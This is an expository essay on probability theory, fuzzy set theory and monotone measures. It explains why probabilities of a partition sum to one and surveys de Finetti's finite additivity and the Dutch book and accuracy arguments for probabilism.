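# Why probabilities of exclusive events sum to one and fuzzy degrees need not

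## Events, truth and the three kinds of degree

Probability theory measures how likely events are, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The probabilities of mutually exclusive events that cover every possible outcome must add up to one. If the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, the probability of no rain is 0.7.

Two newer theories use the same scale without that requirement. Fuzzy set theory deals with categories that have no sharp edge, such as "tall" or "red", and its numbers express how far a thing belongs to one. The theory of monotone measures deals with uncertain events, as probability theory does, but requires only that the two ends of the scale are fixed and that an event never gets a smaller number than any event it contains.

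According to *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, a long misunderstanding about fuzzy sets in artificial intelligence research came from confusing degrees of belief with what logicians call degrees of truth. A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly a person believes a statement. A degree of truth is how far the statement is true when all the facts are known. Someone on the way to the station may have a credence of 0.5 that the train has left, but this does not make the statement half true.

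### Outcomes, events and partitions

The standard vocabulary of events comes from Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), a translation of his 1933 German monograph. Kolmogorov starts from the set of all outcomes regarded in advance as possible. An event is a set of these outcomes, and it occurs if the actual outcome is in the set. The book's example is two tosses of a coin. The four outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the event "both tosses come out the same" is the set that contains HH and TT.

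Once events are sets, "not", "or" and "and" have exact meanings. The complement of an event A, "not A", contains every outcome outside A, so it occurs exactly when A does not. The union, "A or B", contains the outcomes in at least one of the two events, and the intersection, "A and B", contains the outcomes in both.

Events are exclusive if no two of them can occur together, meaning no outcome belongs to more than one. They are exhaustive if at least one of them must occur, meaning every outcome belongs to at least one. A list of events that is both exclusive and exhaustive is a partition, so each outcome belongs to exactly one event on the list. The simplest partition consists of an event and its complement.

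Under Kolmogorov's axioms, no probability is negative, the set of all outcomes has probability 1, and if A and B are exclusive, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B. The last axiom is called additivity. Together, the three axioms imply that the probabilities of the events in a partition sum to one.

The probabilities of exclusive events are guaranteed to sum to one only if the events are also exhaustive, so the common shorthand "exclusive events sum to one" is wrong. Suppose the four outcomes of the two tosses are equally likely. The events "two heads" and "two tails" are exclusive, but each has probability 1/4, and the total is only 1/2 because they leave out HT and TH. Adding the event "the tosses differ", which has probability 1/2, brings the total to one. Exclusive events that are not exhaustive can sum to one only if whatever they omit has probability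 zero. This can happen because, as Kolmogorov remarks, an event with probability zero need not be impossible. Exhaustive events that are not exclusive can sum to more than one. For example, "at least one head" and "at least one tail" each have probability 3/4, which gives a total of 3/2.

With three or more events, the addition rule requires every pair to be exclusive. This is a stronger condition than "incompatible" in Kolmogorov's glossary, which describes any list of events that cannot all occur at once. For example, no outcome belongs to all three of the events "the first toss is heads", "the second toss is heads" and "the tosses differ", but each pair has an outcome in common. Each event has probability 1/2, so the sum is again 3/2.

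### One paint chip in three situations

A single small object, a chip of paint, is enough to separate probability, degree of truth and monotone measure.

In Case 1, the coin-toss chip, someone tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, seals either a clearly red chip or a clearly orange chip in an envelope. "The chip is red" and "the chip is orange" each have probability 0.5. The words are clear, since either chip would be easy to classify. We only lack a fact, which we learn by opening the envelope, and then one probability becomes 1 and the other 0. The 0.5 also describes what happens over many repetitions. If someone prepares a thousand envelopes this way, close to half of them will very probably hold a red chip.

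**Case 2: the chip in plain view.** The chip lies on a table in good light, and its colour is somewhere between red and orange. However precisely a spectrometer measured the reflected light, the question "is it red?" would still have no plain answer. The chip is a borderline case, which means that the word "red" neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. Suppose that "the chip is red" is true to degree 0.6 and "the chip is orange" to degree 0.7.

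Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, introduced the mathematics for such numbers in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). He defined a fuzzy set by a function that gives every object a grade of membership between 0 and 1. An ordinary set is the special case in which every grade is 0 or 1. One of the paper's examples is the class of numbers "much greater than 1", in which 5 has grade 0.01, 10 has grade 0.2, 100 has grade 0.95 and 500 has grade 1. Zadeh acknowledges that the choice of grades is subjective, and the 0.6 and 0.7 for the chip are subjective too. But they describe imprecision that comes from the lack of a sharp criterion for membership, whereas the uncertainty about a coin toss comes from a random process. Zadeh calls the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

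The two degrees for the chip sum to 1.3, which the definition of a fuzzy set allows. "Red" and "orange" each have their own membership function, and no rule relates the two. The grades of different objects in one fuzzy set don't have to sum to a fixed value either. The four grades in Zadeh's example already sum to 2.16. "Orange" is also different from "not red". Zadeh's rule for complements gives "not red" the degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the degrees of "red" and "not red" sum to one by definition.

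In the third case, the envelope again holds a chip that is clearly red or clearly orange, but nobody knows anything about how it got there. *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States* (Dubois, 2011) describes a family of theories that give each statement two numbers in this situation. The degree of certainty measures how far the available information guarantees the statement. The degree of plausibility measures how far the information leaves the statement open, and it equals 1 minus the certainty of the opposite statement. Here neither "red" nor "orange" is guaranteed, so each has certainty 0. Each is also the opposite of the other, so each has plausibility 1 − 0 = 1. "Red or orange" has certainty 1, because the chip must be one or the other.

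Both scales violate additivity. On the certainty scale, two exclusive events with the value 0 have a union with the value 1, and on the plausibility scale, two exclusive events with the value 1 have a union with the value 1. Both scales are still monotone measures. *Monotone Measures-Based Integrals* (Klement and Mesiar) defines these by three conditions: the impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and if A is contained in B, then A gets no more than B. With two outcomes, these conditions only require the values of "red" and "orange" to lie between 0 and 1. With more outcomes, monotonicity restricts the values further, but specifying a measure on *n* outcomes still takes 2ⁿ − 2 values, one for every event except the impossible and the certain one, whereas a probability needs only *n* − 1. For ten outcomes, those counts are 1,022 and nine.

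| Chip | Kind of degree | "Red" | "Orange" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: sealed, chosen by a fair coin | Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Case 2: in plain view, between the colours | Degree of truth | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Case 3: sealed, origin unknown | Certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3: sealed, origin unknown | Plausibility | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One can instead assign probabilities to the unexplained chip. Laplace held that, in the absence of any information, one should treat all possible outcomes as equally likely. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of this rule, known as the principle of indifference. The rule gives "red" and "orange" 0.5 each, exactly as for the coin-toss chip. Dubois objects that equal probabilities then represent both pure randomness and a lack of knowledge, and that nobody can tell from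 the numbers which is meant. *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2018) raises a related objection. Someone who lowers the probability of "red" to 0 must raise that of "orange" to 1, so having no belief in a statement amounts to believing its opposite. The certainty scale distinguishes the two. A defender of probability can answer that the difference between the two envelopes will show up elsewhere, for instance in how readily a person would give up the 0.5 after opening a few more envelopes from the same source. This dispute is about how to represent ignorance, and both sides agree that the chip has a definite colour.

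That agreement sets the two sealed chips apart from the one on the table. The numbers for the sealed chips depend on someone's information and change when that information does. The 0.6 for the visible chip depends on its shade and on the meaning of "red", and it is the same whether or not a person has seen the chip. According to Dubois, how many degrees of truth to allow is a matter of convention, whereas a lack of knowledge is not. Partial truth and lack of knowledge can occur together, as when an envelope hides a chip of some in-between shade.

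### Fuzzy sets and "fuzzy measures"

The terminology obscures the distinction. In "fuzzy set", "fuzzy" means that membership comes in degrees. "Fuzzy logic", in the strict sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fuzzy Logic*, concerns partial truth, and its systems are truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. But a "fuzzy measure" is a monotone measure that need not be additive, and it is defined on ordinary, sharp events.

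The Japanese engineer Michio Sugeno coined the term "fuzzy measure". It is usually dated to his doctoral thesis, *Theory of fuzzy integrals and its applications* (Sugeno, 1974), but *Fuzzy Measure and Fuzzy Integral* (Sugeno, 1972) had already defined a fuzzy measure by dropping the requirement that a measure be additive and keeping the requirement that it be monotone. Zadeh's work inspired the concept, hence the name, but Klement and Mesiar remark that "there is no fuzziness in this concept". Fuzzy sets can enter later, through Sugeno's fuzzy integral, which uses a monotone measure to take a kind of average of a quantity that may be a grade of membership. Even then, the measure itself applies to sharp events.

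"Monotone measure" is a safer term than "fuzzy measure", which is misleading if taken literally. Every probability is a fuzzy measure, because additivity and non-negative values guarantee monotonicity, so the 0.5 and 0.5 for the coin-toss chip form a fuzzy measure. The 0.6 and 0.7 for the borderline chip do not, because they are not values of a function on sharp events.

An older name is "capacity". In *Theory of Capacities* (1953–54), the French mathematician Gustave Choquet systematically studied non-additive functions on sets, more than a decade before Zadeh's paper. He had come to them through a question about Newtonian capacity, a quantity in the mathematics of potentials. The idea of dropping additivity therefore did not come from vagueness, and at first it had little to do with belief either.

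### Excluded middle, non-contradiction and bivalence

Three principles about truth are relevant to the difference between the sealed chips and the visible one. Under the law of excluded middle, "A or not A" is always fully true. Under the law of non-contradiction, "A and not A" is always fully false. Under bivalence, every statement is either true or false, but not both.

The two laws concern compound statements of a certain form, while bivalence concerns the value of each single statement. They are so closely connected that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Many-Valued Logic* treats excluded middle and non-contradiction as the two sides of bivalence. The entry also reports that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz questioned both laws around 1910. Given the ordinary meanings of "or" and "not", bivalence implies excluded middle. If "the chip is red" is true, then "the chip is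 red or not red" is true. If "the chip is red" is false, then "the chip is not red" is true, so the compound is still true.

The reverse argument, from excluded middle to bivalence, goes back to Aristotle and needs more assumptions. The chip is red or it is not red. If it is red, the statement "the chip is red" is true, and if it is not red, the statement is false. So the statement is true or false. Besides excluded middle, this argument relies on reasoning by cases and on the assumption that the statement has one definite meaning. A person can therefore accept excluded middle for the chip and still reject bivalence. One way is the method of supervaluations, due to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which Dubois describes in connection with incomplete information. In this method, we consider every acceptable way of drawing a sharp line around "red". "Red or not red" is true on all of them,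 but "red" is true on some and false on others, so it has no settled truth value.

Ignorance is no reason to give up bivalence. "The chip is red" is either true or false of the chip in its envelope, even though nobody knows which. Some logicians have treated "unknown" as a third truth value, halfway between false and true. In the three-valued system of the American logician Stephen Kleene, if "red" has the value one half, so does "red or not red", even though anyone can be sure that it is true without opening the envelope. Dubois and Prade argue that this is a mistake, because "unknown" describes what someone knows about a statement, whereas a truth value belongs to the statement itself.

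For ordinary events both laws hold automatically. Every outcome is either in a set or outside it, so an event and its complement cover all the outcomes (excluded middle) and share none of them (non-contradiction), which makes them a partition. A partition alone does not guarantee numbers that sum to one. For the unexplained chip, "red" and "orange" form a partition, but their certainties are 0 and 0. The sum also requires additivity, which is a rule about the numbers alone.

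## Why the probabilities of exclusive events add up

Kolmogorov states five axioms for a finite number of events and adds a sixth for infinite collections. The first two concern the events themselves. They require that combining events with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another event, and that the set of all outcomes, Ω, is itself an event. The other three, already introduced, concern the numbers:

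- P(A) is at least 0 for every event A.
- P(Ω) = 1.
- If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

These are formal axioms, like those of geometry, but Kolmogorov also explains how they arose. Suppose someone repeats an experiment *n* times, and A occurs *m*₁ times and B occurs *m*₂ times. If A and B are exclusive, they never occur in the same repetition, so "A or B" occurs exactly *m*₁ + *m*₂ times. Their frequencies therefore add exactly in every series of trials. Since a probability should lie close to the frequency in a long series, Kolmogorov finds it appropriate to make probabilities add too. The working title of this passage was "Empirische Begründung der Axiome" (empirical justification of the axioms), according to *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026).

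The argument from frequencies applies to repeatable experiments. Philosophers usually use separate arguments about bets or accuracy to address whether credences about a one-off event should obey the same axioms.

### The proof for an event and its complement

Four steps lead from the axioms to P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

1. The certain event has probability 1, so P(Ω) = 1.
2. Every outcome is in A or in "not A", so "A or not A" is the same event as Ω, and P(A or not A) = 1. This is excluded middle.
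3. No outcome is in both A and "not A", so the two events are exclusive. This is non-contradiction.
4. The probabilities of exclusive events add, so P(A or not A) = P(A) + P(not A). By step 2 the left side is 1, so the right side is 1 as well.

Kolmogorov's proof takes one line because his notation leaves a step implicit. He writes A + B for a union only when A and B do not overlap, so his premise that A and its complement "add" to the whole set includes both excluded middle and non-contradiction.

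Their role is easier to see when we assign probabilities to sentences instead of sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version of the axioms in which every logical truth of classical logic, such as "A or not A", has probability 1. Someone who prefers a logic without excluded middle has no reason to give "A or not A" the value 1, so the proof stops at step 2.

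The same reasoning works for any finite partition. Take three events A, B and C that are exclusive and exhaustive. Additivity gives P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Since "A or B" has no outcome in common with C, additivity applies again and gives P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = P(Ω) = 1. A partition into *k* events takes *k* − 1 applications. For a fair die, the events "1 or 2", "3, 4 or 5" and "6" have probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which sum to 1.

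A theory that avoids the conclusion has to give up part of the proof. Giving up P(Ω) = 1 would only change the scale, as percentages do. The serious options are to give up excluded middle and non-contradiction, as fuzzy set theory does, or to keep both laws and give up additivity, as monotone measures do. In fuzzy set theory, a chip between red and orange belongs partly to "red" and partly to "not red", so the two categories overlap and their union doesn't fully cover the chip. Their degrees still sum to one, but because Zadeh defined the complement that way, not because of this proof. With monotone measures, "red" and "orange" could both have certainty 0 for the chip of unknown origin.

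### Monotonicity and inclusion-exclusion

The rule that a larger event never gets a smaller number is an axiom for monotone measures but a theorem for probabilities. If B contains A, then B consists of two exclusive parts, A and "B but not A", so P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A).

Additivity also determines what happens when events overlap. "A or B" consists of A and the part of B outside A. B itself consists of that same part and "A and B". So:

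P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A)

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B but not A)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B), the rule of inclusion-exclusion. By this rule, the probabilities of "at least one head" and "at least one tail" in two fair tosses sum to 3/2, because at least one of the two events is certain to occur (probability 1) and both occur half the time (probability 1/2).

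### How many numbers a probability needs

To build a probability on a finite set, Kolmogorov gives each outcome a non-negative number, with a total of 1, and gives each event the sum of the numbers of its outcomes. With *n* outcomes, choosing *n* − 1 of the numbers determines the last. A monotone measure's values for single outcomes don't generally determine its values for larger events. If outcome *a* has 0.2 and outcome *b* has 0.3, a probability must give "*a* or *b*" 0.5, but a monotone measure may give it anything from 0.3 to 1.

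That explains the gap between nine numbers and 1,022 for ten outcomes. For twenty outcomes, the counts are 19 and 1,048,574. People who use monotone measures in practice often choose one between these extremes. *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities* (2007) describes a family of measures, due to Michel Grabisch, that allow interaction only within groups of up to *k* outcomes. When *k* is 1, the measure is additive. When *k* is 2, it has one coefficient for each outcome and one for each pair, with a fixed total, which makes 54 free numbers for ten outcomes. Additive measures need few numbers, which is a good practical reason to use them where they fit, but it is not evidence that a person's uncertainty has such a simple structure.

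### Why the parts do not determine the whole

Additivity makes probability truth-functional for "not", since P(not A) is always 1 − P(A), but not for "or" or "and". When someone tosses a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5. "Heads or heads" is just heads, so it has probability 0.5, but "heads or tails" has probability 1. The parts have probability 0.5 in both cases, so the probability of an "or" statement can't be calculated from the probabilities of its parts alone. The same is true of "and", since "heads and heads" has probability 0.5 and "heads and tails" has probability 0. A general theorem about truth-functional degrees builds on this example.

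The probabilities of A and B do set limits on the probability of "A and B". It can't exceed the smaller of the two, by monotonicity. And because P(A or B) is at most 1, inclusion-exclusion puts P(A and B) at P(A) + P(B) − 1 or more. So

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

For the coin these limits are 0 and 0.5, which are the probabilities of "heads and tails" and "heads and heads" on a single toss. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on Saturday and 0.6 on Sunday, the probability of rain on both days is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the probability of rain on at least one day is between 0.7 and 1.

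To get a single number, the forecaster needs to know how the two days are related. If the events are independent, the probability of both is by definition the product, here 0.42. Kolmogorov credits independence with giving probability theory its "peculiar stamp", but it is an extra assumption about the events, and it is probably false for the weather on consecutive days. When it does hold, far fewer numbers are needed to specify the probabilities. Ten tosses of possibly biased coins have 1,024 joint outcomes, so specifying their probabilities takes 1,023 numbers in general, but only ten if the tosses are independent.

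Even the probabilities of every single event and every pair may not determine the probability that all the events happen together. Kolmogorov takes an example from the mathematician Sergei Bernstein that can be built from two fair coin tosses. The events "the first toss is heads", "the second toss is heads" and "the tosses agree" each have probability 1/2. Any two of them happen together with probability 1/4, and so do all three. If "the tosses differ" replaces "the tosses agree", the probabilities of the single events and the pairs stay the same, but the three events can no longer all happen together.

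### Infinitely many exclusive events

The proof for partitions joins events one at a time, so it works only for finite lists. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until the first head. The probability that this takes exactly *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, and the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is 1. But additivity for two events at a time, known as finite additivity, does not guarantee that the probabilities in every infinite partition sum to 1. Countable additivity guarantees this by extending the rule to any list of exclusive events that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probability that one of them occurs is then the sum of all their probabilities.

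Kolmogorov derives countable additivity from a sixth axiom, continuity. The axiom requires that if each event in a sequence is contained in the one before, and no outcome is common to all of them, their probabilities approach 0. Describing an observable process takes only finitely many events, so Kolmogorov considers it "almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning". He adopts the axiom "arbitrarily" because researchers have found it expedient.

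The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought this was not good enough. His counterexample is a lottery with a ticket for every whole number 1, 2, 3, …, in which every ticket has the same probability. That probability must be 0, because if it were positive, say 1/1000, any 1,001 tickets would have a total probability above 1. Countable additivity rules the lottery out, because the tickets' probabilities sum to 0 even though some ticket is certain to win. Finite additivity permits it, since any finite set of tickets has probability 0 and the remaining tickets together have probability 1. The lottery also breaks the continuity axiom, because "the winning number is above *n*" has probability 1 for every *n*, though no number is above every *n*.

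A probability of this kind exists. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, builds one from fair draws among the first *n* tickets. As *n* grows, the probability of ticket 7, which is 1/*n*, approaches 0, the probability of an even number approaches 1/2, and the probability that some ticket wins stays at 1. For some sets of tickets the probabilities do not converge, but de Finetti showed that one can assign values to those sets too without violating finite additivity.

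Every ticket in such a lottery can have the same probability, but the probabilities of sets of tickets cannot all stay the same however the organisers relabel the tickets. Pruss (2022) gives a short proof. Relabelling can turn the even numbers into the odd numbers, into the multiples of four, or into the remaining even numbers, so all four sets would have the same probability. The multiples of four and the remaining even numbers together make up the even numbers, so this probability would have to equal twice itself, which makes it 0. The even and odd numbers together would then have probability 0 instead of 1. The proof does not apply if sets such as the even numbers have no defined probability.

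### De Finetti's case and the replies to it

De Finetti objected that countable additivity imposes a bias, because it requires a person who considers the infinite lottery to give some finite set of tickets a total probability of at least 99%. The person may have no reason to favour any tickets, and de Finetti found it strange that a purely formal axiom should make them do so. He also held that the laws of probability need proof. His own proof starts from the requirement that a person's betting prices should not allow a sure loss, and it yields only finite additivity. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that the American statistician Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities from axioms about preferences, also knew of no argument for requiring more.

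The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet disagreed in an exchange of open letters in 1930, which Regazzini describes. Fréchet argued that after any number of draws, the frequencies of all the tickets add up to exactly one, so the probabilities they estimate should too. De Finetti replied that the step from frequencies to their limits is not valid for infinitely many tickets. In his lottery, *n* draws will almost certainly produce *n* different tickets, each with frequency 1/*n*. These frequencies always add up to one, but as the draws continue they do not approach any set of probabilities that sums to one. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because counting supports finite additivity but does not settle whether the rule extends to infinitely many events.

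Finite additivity alone has odd consequences for repeated trials too. Vovk constructs a finitely additive probability under which an event has probability 0 of occurring within any number of trials fixed in advance, but probability 1 of occurring eventually. The number of the trial on which it first occurs has probability 0 of taking any particular value, like the number of the winning ticket in de Finetti's lottery.

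In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran argues that the assignment in de Finetti's fair lottery should not count as a probability at all. In a second lottery on the same tickets, the winning number is the number of tosses a fair coin needs to produce its first head. Ticket *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ in the coin lottery and 0 in de Finetti's, so every ticket is more likely to win in the coin lottery. Every ticket holder would want to switch, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran takes it as a principle that one probability assignment cannot give every ticket a higher chance than another does. A defender of de Finetti can answer that this begs the question. The principle assumes that if some tickets gain probability, others must lose it, but in the fair lottery the total probability of 1 does not come from the individual tickets.

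The comparison at least answers the complaint that stopping at countable additivity is arbitrary. Nearly everyone accepts that a point chosen at random on a line has probability 0 of being any particular point, and those zeros don't sum to one either. But a line has too many points to list as first, second, third and so on, so no rival probability could give every point a positive value. Easwaran's principle therefore rules out the infinite lottery but allows the random point.

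The probabilist Lester Dubins raised a different difficulty. Suppose a number on a screen comes from either de Finetti's lottery or the coin lottery, and a person gives each possibility probability 1/2. Whatever number appears, it had probability 0 under de Finetti's lottery and a positive probability under the coin lottery, so by Bayes's theorem the person must now give the coin lottery probability 1. The person knows this will happen before looking, yet still starts at 1/2. De Finetti attributed such results to the surprises that always come with infinity. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, regards this one as a real inconsistency and proposes to exclude it with the rule that if each statement on an infinite numbered list has probability 1, then so does the statement that all of them are true. In de Finetti's lottery, "ticket 1 does not win", "ticket 2 does not win" and so on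 each have probability 1, but they can't all be true, so the rule forbids the lottery.

Howson's rule is weaker than countable additivity, and he leaves open whether to adopt the full axiom. Bartha is more willing to accept the lottery as an exception that one can identify and isolate without doubting countable additivity elsewhere. Neither position affects finite partitions, for which de Finetti and his critics both require the probabilities to sum to one.

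## Arguments that degrees of belief should be additive

Suppose Anna has credence 0.4 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.4 that it will not. Kolmogorov's axioms define what a probability is. They imply that Anna's credences are not probabilities, but not that she has made a mistake. According to probabilism, she has made a mistake because rational credences must obey the axioms. Defenders of this view have argued for it from the bets that someone like Anna would accept, from the accuracy of her credences, and from general conditions on any scale of plausibility. These arguments all concern ordinary statements, which are either true or false.

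### Bets that lose whatever happens

The betting argument goes back to "Truth and Probability", an essay that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and de Finetti developed it independently. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees one party a loss. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if a certain statement is true and nothing if it is false. The argument then runs:

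1. A person's credence in a statement is the price, in pounds, at which she would willingly either buy or sell the ticket.
2. If she finds each of several trades acceptable, she finds all of them together acceptable.
3. If her prices break the axioms of probability, some set of trades at those prices loses her money whatever happens. If they obey the axioms, no set does.
4. It is irrational to find such a set of trades acceptable.
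5. So it is irrational to have credences that break the axioms.

Anna values each weather ticket at 40p. A bookmaker buys the rain ticket and the no-rain ticket from her for a total of 80p. One of the tickets must win, so Anna pays out £1 and loses 20p overall. If her credences had both been 0.6, the bookmaker would have sold her both tickets for £1.20 and paid her back £1.

The proof for any two exclusive events A and B is similar. Suppose Anna's prices for tickets on A, on B and on "A or B" are *p*, *q* and *r*, and *r* is less than *p* + *q*. The bookmaker sells her the tickets on A and on B and buys the ticket on "A or B" from her. She is now down by *p* + *q* − *r*. Nothing that happens later changes this, because at most one of her two tickets pays, and it pays exactly when she has to pay out on the third. If *r* is greater than *p* + *q*, the bookmaker reverses every trade.

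Hájek stresses in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the second half of premise 3 matters as much as the first. If everyone were open to sure losses, Anna would gain nothing by changing her credences. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that people who obey the axioms are safe from sure losses. When prices are probabilities, the average gain from each trade, weighted by those probabilities, is zero. The average gain from any set of trades is then also zero, so no set can lose money in every case.

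In an earlier paper, *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005), Hájek pointed out that prices that break the axioms can also guarantee a gain. Anna, for example, would also buy both tickets at 40p each, and would then make 20p whatever the weather. People whose prices obey the axioms can't make a sure gain by trading at their own prices. So if a possible sure loss counts against Anna's credences, a possible sure gain should count in their favour. Hájek's solution is that people also accept prices better than their own. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly buy both tickets at 40p and make the same 20p. Sure gains are therefore open to everyone, but only people who break the axioms can suffer a sure loss from trades they consider fair or better.

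### What a price reveals about a credence

Many people would not buy and sell at the same price. A cautious person might pay at most 40p for either weather ticket and sell either for no less than 60p, and no bookmaker can exploit those prices. Separate buying and selling prices are one starting point for theories that represent ignorance by a pair of numbers. If Anna's 0.4 and 0.4 are only buying prices, the argument gives her no reason to raise them.

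Betting prices can also differ from credences because of what the bettor needs the money for. In Hájek's example, someone needs one more dollar for the bus home and will gamble for it at otherwise unreasonable odds. Defenders of the argument can replace money with utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. But the usual definition of utility, which also comes from Ramsey, starts from axioms about a person's preferences. Those axioms already imply that the person acts on probabilities, so the bets are unnecessary.

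Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses Brian Hedden's different challenge to the link between credences and prices. Hedden holds that people should judge a trade by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by their credence in it. If Anna sells the rain ticket for 40p, she loses 60p if it rains and keeps 40p if it doesn't. The sale's expected utility for her is 0.4 × (−60) + 0.4 × 40 = −8p, so she should refuse. By the same calculation, her break-even price for either ticket is 50p, the same as for someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so the bookmaker's scheme fails.

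Pettigrew replies that Hedden's rule has strange consequences for people whose credences are not additive. Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry. Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Under the rule, each should pay anything up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, because the only outcome in which they lose money has no weight. Surely Dima may refuse to pay £99. The rule can also produce contradictory results. Someone might have credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but 0.2 each in rain with wind and rain without wind, and 0.3 each in the two dry possibilities. Under the rule, this person should bet on rain when considering two outcomes but against rain when considering four.

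Other cases favour Hedden's side. If credences set prices, someone with credence 0.99 in a statement and 0.99 in its negation would have to pay £98 for a £100 ticket, which seems reckless. Pettigrew therefore proposes that people with non-additive credences may choose by either method. Anna's credences then permit a sure loss but don't require one, so the argument needs a stronger final premise, that credences are irrational if they even permit a sure loss. Pettigrew expects most people who accept the original premise to accept this one.

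### The value of a package of bets

The bookmaker's profit also depends on adding Anna's trades together. Premise 2 relies on the package principle, by which the value of a collection of bets is the sum of the values of the single bets. This can fail when two prizes are each too small to buy a bus ticket, and so nearly worthless alone, but valuable together. It can also fail when placing one bet affects another. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her mood worse. Restricting the argument to bets that do not interfere with each other would leave a gap, because a person might break the axioms only when bets do interfere.

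Henry Kyburg and Frederic Schick raised the more serious objection that the package principle assumes what the argument should prove. The two weather tickets are together worth exactly £1, since one of them must pay, so the package principle requires their separate prices to add up to £1. This is additivity applied to prices instead of credences, and someone who doubts additivity for credences has no obvious reason to accept it for prices.

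Ramsey's defenders answer that the sure loss only illustrates a deeper fault. Ramsey wrote that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend on how someone described the options, "which would be absurd". Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing two values at the same time. Anna values £1 in cash at £1 but seems to value the equivalent pair of weather tickets at 80p.

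A critic of the package principle can argue that Anna may value the pair at £1 and each ticket alone at 40p, just as a pair of shoes is worth more than twice the price of one shoe. A dislike of uncertainty, which the pair removes, would naturally explain why she would pay only 40p for a single ticket, but not why she would sell one at that price. Selling a single ticket exposes her to a loss, so if she dislikes uncertainty she should ask for more than 40p. Anyone who defends her in this way therefore also gives up the premise that she buys and sells at one price. If a single price does measure her attitude to each ticket, the package principle is much harder to reject.

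The principle is weakest when there are infinitely many bets, as a betting argument for countable additivity requires. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. Eve wants as many as she can have, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each slice is worth taking, whichever others she takes, yet taking them all would be a disaster. If infinitely many good choices can be bad together, a sure loss from infinitely many bets need not show that the bettor is irrational. This supports de Finetti's decision to stop at finite additivity.

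If all its premises hold, the argument shows that a rational person's prices for bets are additive, but not necessarily that their degrees of belief are. Hájek repeats David Christensen's analogy that if Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the laws of probability, breaking them would be unwise, but the threat of torture would not make the beliefs themselves defective. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen also imagines beings that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of A than of "A or B", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it has no bets to lose.

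To fix this, Christensen says that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, whether or not the person would bet at them. A credence of 2/3, for instance, sanctions odds of 2 to 1. If betting at the odds a set of credences sanctions would guarantee a loss, and anyone could work this out in advance, the credences themselves are defective. This version of the argument doesn't depend on how people behave, but it still assumes that bets that are fair individually are fair together. The dispute about packages therefore remains, and Christensen doesn't regard the argument as conclusive.

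### Credences that are closer to the truth

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, set out to defend the axioms without any appeal to money or preferences. Joyce starts from the idea that credences are estimates of truth values, where a true statement has the value 1 and a false one 0. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the right value. In its simplest form, the argument is this:

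1. A person's credences should be as accurate as possible.
2. The inaccuracy of a set of credences is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its statement.
3. If a set of credences breaks the axioms, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. No set that obeys the axioms can be beaten in this way.
4. It is irrational to hold credences that are sure to be less accurate than a particular alternative that nothing beats in turn.
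5. So it is irrational to hold credences that break the axioms.

Anna's inaccuracy is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 if it rains, and the same if it stays dry. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. She can therefore be sure, before knowing anything about the weather, that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate.

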